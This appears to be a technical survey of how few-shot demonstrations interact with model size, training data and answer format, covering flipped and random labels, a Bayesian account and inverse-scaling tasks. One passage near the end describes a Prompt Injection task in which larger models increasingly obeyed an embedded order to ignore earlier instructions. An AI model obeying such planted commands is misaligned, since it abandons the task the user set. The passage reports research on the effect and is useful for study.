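The larger models have stronger semantic priors, but they still follow flipped labels because the demonstrations' influence grows even faster with model size. The two effects cancel out in the 0.6B model, but in the 8B model the demonstrations outweigh the prior, making the flipped label 2.9 times as probable as the natural one. The last column is the clearest evidence that larger models learn more from the pairing, because its labels carry no meaning that could help. In that column, the demonstrated label is 1.4 times as probable as the other in the smallest model and 11 times as probable in the largest.

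These numbers may also explain why the ability seemed to appear suddenly in 2023. Accuracy depends only on which label scores higher. If *R* gradually overtakes *P*, the margin on flipped labels rises smoothly, but accuracy can jump as the answers change from mostly natural to mostly flipped over a small range of model sizes.

Gao and Gao then looked for the parts of the model responsible by disabling attention heads, the small components that move information from one position in the text to another, one at a time. At every size they found heads that pick out the demonstrations of the same kind as the question and copy their labels, and others that reduce the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of this second group rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the flipped-label margin rose with it. So the small models have the same mechanisms as the large ones,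 but in a weaker form.

The instruction-tuned 4B model had an *R* of 7.30 and a *P* of 6.75. Tuning multiplied both by about 2.5 and barely changed the balance between them, a much milder effect than in Flan-PaLM.

An 8B model from Qwen3 thus preferred the flipped labels, while GPT-3, with more than 20 times as many parameters, reached only chance level. The tasks differ, and Gao and Gao's are probably easier. Still, size seems unlikely to explain this result, and differences in training are a more likely reason.

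### Whether more examples help small models catch up

Adding demonstrations tended to widen the gap between small and large models in the vision-language families that Wang and colleagues tested with up to 32 demonstrations, which suggests that small models need more than extra examples. Qwen3.5 4B improved with 4 demonstrations and then declined with 16, whereas the 27B model kept most of its gains. On harder questions, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored lower with 4 or 16 demonstrations than with none.

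Wang and colleagues suggest that length may be the cause, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take up more than 100,000 tokens. A test that long measures both how well a model handles long inputs and how well it learns a rule. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning cause the same problem. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), one worked geometry problem is about 30 times as long as one example from a test of sorting bank customers' queries, and the main comparisons stop at 128 demonstrations. For short labels, Krishna Kumar cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues in which smaller models struggled to override label meanings even with hundreds of demonstrations.

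The kind of example matters too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of film reviews with edits such as changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels so that every demonstration was still correct. Putting edited reviews among the 32 demonstrations lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, sometimes below the zero-shot score, and smaller models tended to lose more. A model that had learned the general rule should have lost little. Qiu and colleagues think that a prompt full of negations leads a model to treat reversal as part of the task. If so, the smaller models picked up a pattern in the wording that the larger ones were better at ignoring.

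### A measure that barely changes with size

One well-known result seems to contradict all this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning on ordinary text, with no task and no demonstrations. They used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their measure is how far the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

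drop = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

After an early stage of training, this drop was roughly the same for every model, from tiny two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Changing the two positions made little difference, though with some choices the drop was slightly larger for the small models.

The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained their whole advantage very early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens, and kept it from then on. If a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1 (invented figures), both drop by 0.4, and the measure doesn't reflect the large model's lead of 0.5. The few-shot gain starts from no demonstrations, whereas this measure starts at token 50, by which point a prompt like the one above would already contain several.

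The two measures also average over different kinds of predictions. Few tokens in ordinary text resemble "foo" after a bad review, so a large model could predict those far better without changing the average much. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that larger models may need less information from the text because they learned more in training, so their predictions would improve less later in the text. With unrelated labels, even a large model has to use the prompt, because it can't have learned in training what "foo" stands for.

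So the drop in loss can stay nearly constant across model sizes while the gain on unrelated labels rises with size. Olsson and colleagues found the constancy hard to explain, and noted that an equal drop is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss.

Some researchers attribute much of in-context learning to "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested how much models of three sizes depend on these heads. In models they had trained only on natural text, they removed the 2% of heads in each layer that behaved most like induction heads. Scores on a set of simple word tasks with ten demonstrations fell by 22.6% in the 0.13B model, 14.6% in the 0.5B model and 19.5% in the 1B model. Removing the same number of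 random heads lowered scores by at most 4.2%. The models relied on induction heads at every size, but this reliance did not steadily rise or fall as the models got larger.

### Evidence from ordinary benchmarks

Among models small enough to run on a phone, larger ones also seem to gain more on benchmarks with natural labels. These benchmarks show whether the trend appears in everyday use, but they can't separate learning a rule from learning the answer format. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters and compared five demonstrations with none on eight tests of common sense and problem solving. The demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.1% on average. The gain tended to rise with size, and some of the smallest models lost accuracy. As with GPT-3, demonstrations did almost nothing on HellaSwag. The trend with size is weak evidence,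 though, because the models come from many developers and differ in training data as well as size.

Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, kept the training data fixed within each family. They tested XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, at sizes from about 0.6 to 7.5 billion parameters. One task was to sort sentences in 204 languages into seven topics, with two demonstrations per topic, and the other was to translate into English, with two demonstrations in all. For each family they fitted a straight line to the scores against size, once without demonstrations and once with them. The slope of the second line minus the slope of the first gives the slope of the few-shot gain. In this table, a positive number means that larger models gained more:

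| Models and languages | Topic sorting | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM, languages in its training data | 0.015 | −0.020 |
| XGLM, other languages | −0.012 | −0.001 |
| BLOOM, languages in its training data | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| BLOOM, other languages | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| BLOOMZ, languages in its training data | 0.046 | – |
| BLOOMZ, other languages | 0.038 | – |

On topic sorting, larger models made better use of the demonstrations in five of the six cases, the exception being XGLM on languages outside its training data. In four of the six, the demonstrations lowered the smaller models' scores. The answer was always whichever of the seven topics the model rated most probable, so the demonstrations can't have helped by preventing answers that weren't topics. BLOOM's 1.1B model scored below its 560M model on this task, whether or not the language was in the training data. Translation showed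 no consistent trend. BLOOMZ has no translation figures because its tuning data included part of the test set, but its scores fell when demonstrations were added to the prompt.

Sabry and Belz's results show that size can have little effect among very small models. With demonstrations in the prompt, the average score over 14 standard benchmarks was 22.7 at 0.13B, 23.6 at 0.5B and 24.2 at 1B. These few-shot scores don't measure how much the demonstrations helped. They rise by only 1.5 points, even though the larger models also trained on more text, in proportion to their size. The study matched computing power between training recipes at each size, but not between sizes. The benchmarks include school mathematics problems and exam questions across dozens of subjects, many of which are probably too hard for all three models.

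### The same size with different training text

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model modeled on GPT-3. Each version has 1.3 billion parameters but was trained on text from a different source. The table shows accuracy at judging film reviews and F1 at sorting news headlines into topics, with no demonstrations and with 70.

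| Training text | Reviews, none | Reviews, 70 | Headlines, none | Headlines, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 61.7 | 84.6 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 75.3 | 83.5 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Comment threads | 57.7 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| Online communities | 69.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| News | 55.0 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 14.4 |

On film reviews, the few-shot gain ranges from +22.9 points for the model trained on all sources to −11.6 for the one trained on online communities. By comparison, the average gain on the 24 existing language tests in the GPT-3 data differed by less than 7 points between the smallest and largest models. Training on relevant text did not guarantee that demonstrations would help. The model trained on news was among the best at sorting headlines without demonstrations, but 70 demonstrations lowered its score by more than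 33 points.

The differences remained when Shin and colleagues cut several of the sources to 27 billion tokens each, so length doesn't explain them. The blog model still scored 80.3% on reviews with demonstrations, and the community model scored 49.9%. General skill at predicting text doesn't explain the differences either, because the community model ranked second on that measure among models trained on a single source, behind the blog model. Variety seems to help. A model trained on both the question-and-answer site and an encyclopedia could learn from demonstrations, although models trained on either one alone could not.

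Because these effects are so large, a difference in few-shot gain between two models is weak evidence about the role of size unless both had the same training. Even models in the same family sometimes have different training. Lu and colleagues note that Alibaba trained the 0.5B Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens and the 1.5B model on 7 trillion.

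## Learning the expected answer format, where weaker models tend to gain more

When the labels are "foo" and "bar", a model has to learn the rule from the examples, and larger models tend to do that better. On most benchmark questions, a model has already learned the rule in training and may lack only the answer format: which labels to use, how long the answer should be and how to lay it out. A model has less to gain from examples if it also learned the format in training or gets it from a clear instruction.

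### Random labels

Here is the three-shot headline prompt from the start, with labels drawn at random:

```
Give the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science.
Keeper saves two penalties in cup final -> Science
Probe finds ice beneath crater floor -> World
Neighbours reopen border after ten years -> Sports
Chipmaker doubles its quarterly profit ->
```

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, which kept the format but removed the useful pairing of inputs and labels. The study tested six language models, from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Scores typically fell by no more than 5 points, and most of the few-shot gain remained. Using random English words as labels usually lowered scores more.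 Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help largely by showing the label set, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

The random-label result shows that a model often doesn't need correct pairings on a task it learned in training, but not that it is unable to use them. Large models did follow the pairing in the flipped-label experiments. The results may differ because flipped labels follow a consistent rule and random labels don't. Without a rule to follow, models that can use the pairings and models that ignore them may both fall back on what they learned in training.

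Pan and colleagues used random labels to compare model sizes. Scores from task recognition alone improved little with size, while the ability to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels improved a lot. If small models recognise a task from examples about as well as large ones do, the few-shot gain on familiar tasks depends mostly on how well each model recognises the task without examples.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

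Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a mathematical account in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word of a document, a language model has to work out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues proposed that a model handles a prompt the same way, by inferring which of the tasks it knows would produce such a text. In simplified form,

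*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | task, prompt) × *p*(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model might be facing. Demonstrations mainly change the last factor. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds on the right task by a ratio: how probable the demonstration is under the right task, divided by how probable it is under the alternative.

In this invented example, two models are equally good at sorting headlines. Each gets 90% right once it has identified the task, and none right otherwise. Without demonstrations, model A gives the right task a probability of 20% (it is more likely to write another headline), and model B gives it 95%. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right task by 4.

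| Demonstrations | A: right task | A: score | B: right task | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 18.0 | 95.0% | 85.5 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0 | 98.7% | 88.8 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 72.0 | 99.7% | 89.7 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 84.7 | 99.9% | 89.9 |

Model A gains 66.7 points and model B gains 4.4, although neither has learned anything about headlines. If *a* is the share a model gets right once it has the task, and *p*ₖ is the probability it gives the right task after *k* demonstrations, then

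*G*(*k*) = *a* × (*p*ₖ − *p*₀) ≤ *a* × (1 − *p*₀)

A model gains little from examples, however many it gets, if it already recognises the task (*p*₀ near 1) or can't do it (*a* near 0).

Model size doesn't appear in this formula. Instruction tuning can raise *p*₀ without adding parameters, and a large base model can have a low *p*₀. Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text with a simple statistical structure. In their experiments on such text, larger models made better use of examples than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text no better. The account also fits familiar tasks better than new ones. To cover the labels "foo" and "bar", the tasks a model chooses among would have to include something as general as "copy the label that goes with similar inputs".

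### Four examples for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B

*TextReasoningBench* evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on five classification tests, with four demonstrations and with none. Each model answered both directly and after being told to think step by step. The table shows the few-shot gain in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Test | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
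|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.67 | 1.37 | 7.75 | 1.07 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.80 | 1.11 | −3.49 | 9.96 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.15 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | 0.83 | 3.17 | 16.63 | 12.09 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | 1.02 | 2.93 | 10.33 | 10.14 |

GPT-5.2 gained in every comparison, by an average of 0.8 points with direct answers and 1.9 with step-by-step answers. Qwen3-8B's average gains were 6.4 and 7.1 points, respectively. The paper's text describes the gains as typically 1–3% for GPT-5.2 and often more than 10% for Qwen3-8B, but most of those percentages are relative changes, not percentage points. The 32.30% improvement on sarcasm is 10.33 points, and the 4.27% loss on TREC is 3.49 points. Qwen3-8B gained more than 10 points in four of its ten comparisons.

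The weaker model's greater room to improve explains only part of the difference. Qwen3-8B gained more accuracy points than GPT-5.2 in eight of the ten comparisons and removed a larger share of its errors in seven.

The answer format in the narrow sense can't explain it either, because the zero-shot prompt already listed the labels and prescribed the layout. On the sarcasm test, which has two labels, Qwen3-8B's direct answers were right 32.1% of the time without examples and 43.9% with four, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The same model reached 58.6% with no examples when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, and 80.3% with a compute-heavy procedure that explores several branches of reasoning. It could evidently do much better than its direct answers suggested. A score as low as 32.1% probably reflects a strong lean towards one label, and the examples seem to have partly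 corrected that lean. This is close to what Min and colleagues had in mind, if "format" includes how readily to use each label.

The loss on TREC amounts to about 15 of 500 questions. *TextReasoningBench* suggests that the model overfitted to the demonstrations. The number of demonstrations may have contributed, since four examples can show at most four of TREC's six question types. With step-by-step answers, the same model gained on TREC, so it was able to use examples on that test.

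### Comparing sizes within a family

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B differ in developer, training and starting score, and OpenAI hasn't said how many parameters GPT-5.2 has. Most studies that find larger gains in smaller models have the same weakness, because they compare models from different families, so size, training and room to improve vary together. Fewer studies compare models of different sizes from the same family.

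*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned Llama models on a task with a demanding output format. The models read messages between patients and clinicians and had to return structured data for each relevant passage, with a code for the kind of communication, a more specific sub-code valid under that code, and the exact words supporting the choice. The table shows F1 for the codes when the models were given detailed instructions on the rules and layout.

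| Model | No examples | One | Two | Gain from two | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.65 | 30.99 | 35.36 | 10.71 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.66 | 43.38 | 50.12 | 10.46 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.84 | 54.96 | 59.99 | 7.15 | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.92 | 69.63 | 70.96 | 2.04 | 7% |

The gain in points shrinks with each increase in model size. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain is about the same for the three smaller models and clearly different only for the 70B model. The four models also come from three different releases, so they differ in training as well as size.

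The 1B model improved much more on the supporting quotations, where its F1 rose from 8.51 to 30.03 with two examples. The 8B model's F1 fell from 65.69 to 59.21, and the 70B model's from 84.70 to 83.68. Copying a passage exactly mostly depends on following the required format, so the examples evidently helped the model that had been failing at this and hindered the two that could already do it.

Fodeh and colleagues report even larger two-shot gains, such as a rise from 30.36 to 50.12 in code F1 for the 3B model. But those figures compare the detailed instruction with a plainer one, whose two-shot and zero-shot scores are identical in the paper's table, so they mix the effect of adding examples with the effect of changing the instruction. The gains in the table above were measured with the same instruction throughout.

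With the plainer instruction and no examples, the 8B model scored exactly 0 on codes and sub-codes, below the 1B model's 27.60 on codes, but it scored 42.65 on quotations. It was finding relevant passages, but none of its labels counted as correct. A single example raised its code score to 51.08, and the detailed instruction raised it to 52.84 without any examples. Like the zeros in GPT-3's table, the 8B model's zero on codes reflects the form of the output more than the model's ability.

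*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on multiple-choice questions with images from the US chemistry olympiad, giving each model zero to five examples. On the local exams, the 3B model rose from 30.9% to 37.5% with four examples, the 7B model from 36.8% to 40.1% with five, and GPT-4.1-mini from 48.3% to 50.7%. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least, whether the gain is measured in points, share of errors removed or log-odds. None of the three was near the top of the scale, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the stronger models' smaller gains. The 3B model still scored lower than the 7B model.

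On the national exams, which depend more on the images, examples helped little. The 3B model gained at most 2.1 points, the 7B model declined slightly and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.7. Examples of other questions can't teach a model to read a titration curve. The 3B model also hadn't benefited from the answer choices. When Cui and colleagues removed them, its zero-shot score rose by 1.0 point on the local exams and 3.3 on the national ones. It may therefore have had more to learn from seeing how questions, choices and answers fit together.

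The 3B model's gain of 6.6 points is less certain than its reported *p*-value, below 0.001, suggests. The test compares five repeated runs on the same questions, so it accounts for variation between runs but not for which questions happened to be in the exams. The 95% confidence interval for the model's zero-shot score runs from 24.9% to 37.5%, and its best few-shot score is at the upper end of that range.

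### Large models with weak starting scores

If gains depend on recognising the task, a large model that misreads it should also gain a lot. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) report such a case in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked 28 models yes-or-no questions about generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one may reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Many prompts asked whether one can "defeasibly infer" something, a technical phrase that a model could easily take to mean strict proof.

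The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 78.2% without examples and gained 16.3 points with them. The August 2024 version scored 89.0% without examples and lost 0.7 points with them. Both are flagship models, so small size can't explain the May version's gain. Telling the May version to reason step by step, without giving it examples, raised its score by 17.4 points. It could evidently do the reasoning without examples, so the examples probably helped by showing it what the question meant.

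Across the 28 models, the ten that scored below 60% at zero-shot gained 14.6 points on average, and none of them lost. The other eighteen all started at 78% or above. They gained 1.6 points on average, and six of them lost. Some of that contrast would appear even if the gains were random, because a low first score is partly bad luck. It is still a much clearer pattern than anything to do with size, as the sibling models show:

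| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot gain | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.2 | 28.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 79.9 | 2.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1 | −1.0 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | 2.3 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 | 8.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | −10.3 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | −0.5 | 84.6 |

In Gemma 2, the larger model started lower and gained more. In Llama 3.1, the examples reversed the order and put the larger model ahead, because they harmed the smaller one. Llama 2 shows the opposite kind of change. The 70B model led the 7B model by 26.9 points without examples, but the 7B model's extra gain was 29.7 points, enough to put it ahead. (Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran the two 70B models with weights compressed to 3 bits each and the smaller open models with 6, which may have held the 70B models back.)

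A weak zero-shot score doesn't guarantee a gain from examples. Llama 2 Chat 70B had almost the same zero-shot score as the May version of GPT-4o, and its score fell with examples. In the Bayesian account, a low score can come from a low *p*₀, which examples can fix, or from a low *a*, which they can't, and the zero-shot score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Worked solutions and a scoring fault

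Demonstrations for mathematics problems are usually chain-of-thought examples, which write out the reasoning before the answer and so might teach a model how to solve the problem as well as how to format the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether they still teach models how to solve problems. They used instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of problems, GSM8K (1,319 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems).

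Part of the apparent gain from examples on GSM8K came from a fault in the scoring. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model put 18 in the box and then added "so she earns $18 over 7 days", the programs would read 7 and mark a correct answer wrong. The standard examples end each solution with "So the answer is" and the number, so models that copied this format put the answer where the programs would read it.

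Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by blanking out parts of the demonstrations while keeping the faulty parser. When they replaced the questions and reasoning with "xxx", the closing phrase alone still improved scores. Removing that phrase too returned scores to the zero-shot level. As in the random-label experiment, demonstrations with no usable content helped as long as they showed where the answer goes.

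When the parser read the box instead, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot ones. That comparison was uneven because only the zero-shot answers got the corrected scoring. Later experiments applied the correction to every condition, and the stronger models still did about as well or better without examples. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of examples and the way they were selected made little difference. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better than the traditional ones but seldom beat a prompt with no examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference, especially for the 72B model.

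Few-shot examples can change which problems a model gets right while barely changing its score. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The examples fixed 92 answers and made 91 correct answers wrong.

Weaker models did gain from examples under the corrected scoring. Accuracy rose significantly for Llama 3.2 1B and for two 2023 models, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples. Qwen2.5 1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as Qwen-7B, so the newer model's training must matter more here than its size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

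They also infer that the examples improved the weaker models' reasoning, because the corrected parser had removed any benefit from format. This is plausible, but the correction fixes only one fault. The examples could also have prompted a model to write out its working in full, or to put the answer in the box at all. Their overall conclusion, that examples now mainly align the format of a strong model's answers, is well supported for these two sets of problems, but they didn't test other kinds of reasoning.

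### When examples lower a strong model's score

Examples have little to offer a strong model that already knows the answer format, and they can even lower its performance. The most often cited case is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one of the best-known open reasoning models, reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance. It advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly instead. That advice fits the format account, since the description gives the model the same format information as the examples would.

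Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) found in *Absurd World* that few-shot examples lowered accuracy in almost every model they tested. Each question described a penalty shoot-out, gave the rules and asked who won, which takes only a little counting to answer. Some rules were ordinary, and others awarded a point for missing the net or had players shoot a net into a ball. Across 14 models and seven sets of rules, three correct examples lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, answered all 700 questions correctly without examples but scored between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

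The design exaggerates the average loss because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half of the zero-shot questions that the fewest models had answered correctly. Even if that half contained every zero-shot mistake, average accuracy on it would have been about 89% without examples, so the choice of questions can account for at most roughly 5 of the 13 points. It is even less likely to explain R1's loss, since R1 had made no zero-shot mistakes.

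The absurd rules weren't to blame either, because accuracy under the ordinary rules fell by almost as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%. Albright and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest that the models weren't familiar with this style of prompt. Another possibility is that the examples taught the wrong format. The question told models to work out their reasoning before answering. If the example answers gave only the winner, they would have encouraged models to skip the counting. Cheng and colleagues thought that examples similarly led Ministral-8B to copy an oversimplified style of reasoning.

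In *Absurd World*, examples hurt the group with the lowest zero-shot scores more than they hurt the strongest models. That group, seven non-reasoning models chosen for their higher price, lost 18.8 points on average, while the two reasoning models lost 5.4. Gemma 2 27B dropped from 81% to 37% under the ordinary rules. Evidently, weak models can gain the most from informative examples and also lose the most from misleading ones. The reasoning models could not gain from examples because they started at 100%.

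For newer models, the R1 paper's warning is too general. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, gained a little from demonstrations in all ten comparisons in *TextReasoningBench*. But the prompts limited each response to 512 tokens, and the benchmark didn't combine demonstrations with its long-reasoning setting. The benchmark shows that a recent frontier model can benefit from demonstrations when it answers briefly. These studies don't show whether demonstrations help or harm the reasoning models of 2026 when they think at length.

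## Why a larger model can be misled more than a smaller one

A model that is good at finding patterns in a prompt will also find misleading ones, so on some tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones. When scores fall as models get larger, researchers call it "inverse scaling". The best-known evidence about its causes comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that show it. The contest drew 99 submissions and ended with 11 winning tasks (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

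Contestants could try out their tasks on GPT-3. The organisers then ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants couldn't use, to catch tasks that exploited a quirk of one model family. They also had people check the answer keys, since wrong keys would make better models score worse on any task. The checkers agreed with the keys on at least 98% of the questions they saw. "Larger" here means trained with more computing power, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the parameter count. All 11 winners got the lowest of three prizes, partly because few submissions showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

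### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues attribute some of the failures to a strong prior. A model that met a phrase many times in training may complete it from memory even when the prompt asks for something else. A task called Memo Trap tests this:

```
Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence
makes the heart grow

Possible endings: "heavy." or "fonder."
```

The right answer is "heavy". In most model families accuracy fell with every increase in size, and GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. Larger models were better at overriding their priors in the flipped-label experiments, but those prompts contained many demonstrations of the new rule. In Memo Trap, a single instruction competes with a memorised proverb.

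Another proposed cause is an easier "distractor" task that resembles the real one. The authors of NeQA took existing multiple-choice questions and added "not" after "is":

```
A beagle is not a type of ___?
A. dog
B. pigeon
Answer:
```

A model that knows what a beagle is but overlooks the "not" will choose "dog" and be wrong, while a model that knows nothing about beagles will be right half the time by guessing.

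The third cause, unwanted imitation, has only one example among the winners, and it is a weak one. The Modus Tollens task tests whether a model recognizes valid arguments such as this: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. People often get such questions wrong, and a model trained to predict human writing may learn the mistake. In most families, the small models scored close to 100% and the large ones close to 0%. But the right answer to every question is "yes", so a slight change in a model's tendency to answer "yes" could move its score from one extreme to the other without any change in its logic.

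The remaining cause, correct but misleading demonstrations, bears most directly on few-shot prompting. In Hindsight Neglect, each question describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The prompt contains ten correctly answered examples, and in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The test question breaks this pattern. Someone has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The expected value of the bet is

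0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

so the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned "winners decided well" will call it a good decision. Small models guessed. Many larger ones picked up the pattern and were wrong most of the time.

Misleading examples sometimes hurt smaller models more. When Qiu and colleagues filled a prompt with correct but unusual film reviews, smaller models tended to lose more accuracy. Which models lose more may depend on how hard the misleading pattern is to detect. A prompt full of negations is easy to notice, but a model needs some ability to connect the outcomes of ten bets to the answers.

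### From guessing to the wrong task to the right one

According to the distractor account, a small model can do neither the real task nor an easy distractor task, so it guesses. A larger model can do only the distractor task, so it confidently gives the wrong answer. If models keep improving, a still larger one can do the real task, and its score recovers.

A little algebra shows how a more capable model can score lower. Suppose that each question has two options, and that a model does the right task on a share *t* of the questions, does the wrong task on a share *d*, and guesses on the rest. It gets all of the first group right, none of the second and half of the third, so

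accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t* − *d*)/2 = ½ + (*t* − *d*)/2

Accuracy drops below 50% whenever *d* is larger than *t*. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Guesses | Wrong task | Right task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| Large | 5% | 15% | 80% | 82.5% |

The medium model does the right task three times as often as the small one but scores half as high. Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so a score as far below chance as 25% means that something is pushing the model towards wrong answers.

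In the contest, most model families showed only the decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, looked for a recovery in Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. (The first author is not the Wei who led the flipped-label study.) On six of the 11 tasks, scores fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. On Hindsight Neglect, for example, accuracy was 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and scores on one rose with every increase in size.

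A U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the largest model has solved the task. On NeQA the scores from smallest model to largest were 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%, so the largest model still did worse than the smallest. The left side of these curves is also uncertain, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The stages are a hypothesis that Wei and colleagues didn't test. They note that testing a model on the distractor task alone would be an imperfect check, because the two tasks can help as well as hinder each other.

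The account gives a reason to expect recovery on tasks like NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, where a more capable model should eventually work out what the question means. It gives less reason to expect recovery on Memo Trap, since better models also memorise more. Consistent with this, GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect and poorly on Memo Trap.

Performance can also rise with model size and then fall. In a task called Prompt Injection, the model must repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Small models couldn't even copy the sentence. Medium ones could, but the largest increasingly obeyed the command instead.

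Different questions within one test can also follow different curves. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. As models grew, scores on the hard questions followed a U shape, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two patterns cancelled out and the overall score stayed flat, so a flat average may hide both a gain and a loss. The overall score rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

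### What demonstrations changed

If a model is doing the wrong task, a worked example of the right one should help. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding one randomly drawn demonstration to each question. Seven of the tasks originally had no demonstrations and are scored by accuracy. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on them with no demonstrations and with one. Four of the tasks are new here. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must end a repeating pattern unexpectedly. In Into the Unknown, it must choose the fact that adds new information over one that repeats information already in the prompt. In Redefine, it must use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π = 462. In Sig Figs, it must choose a number rounded to, for example, two significant figures over one rounded to two decimal places.

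| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 → 51.7 | 46.3 → 56.0 | 29.0 → 34.7 | 40.0 → 52.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 → 55.9 | 33.5 → 38.3 | 31.0 → 44.1 | 40.2 → 57.8 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 → 2.7 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.0 → 7.1 | 0.1 → 24.4 |
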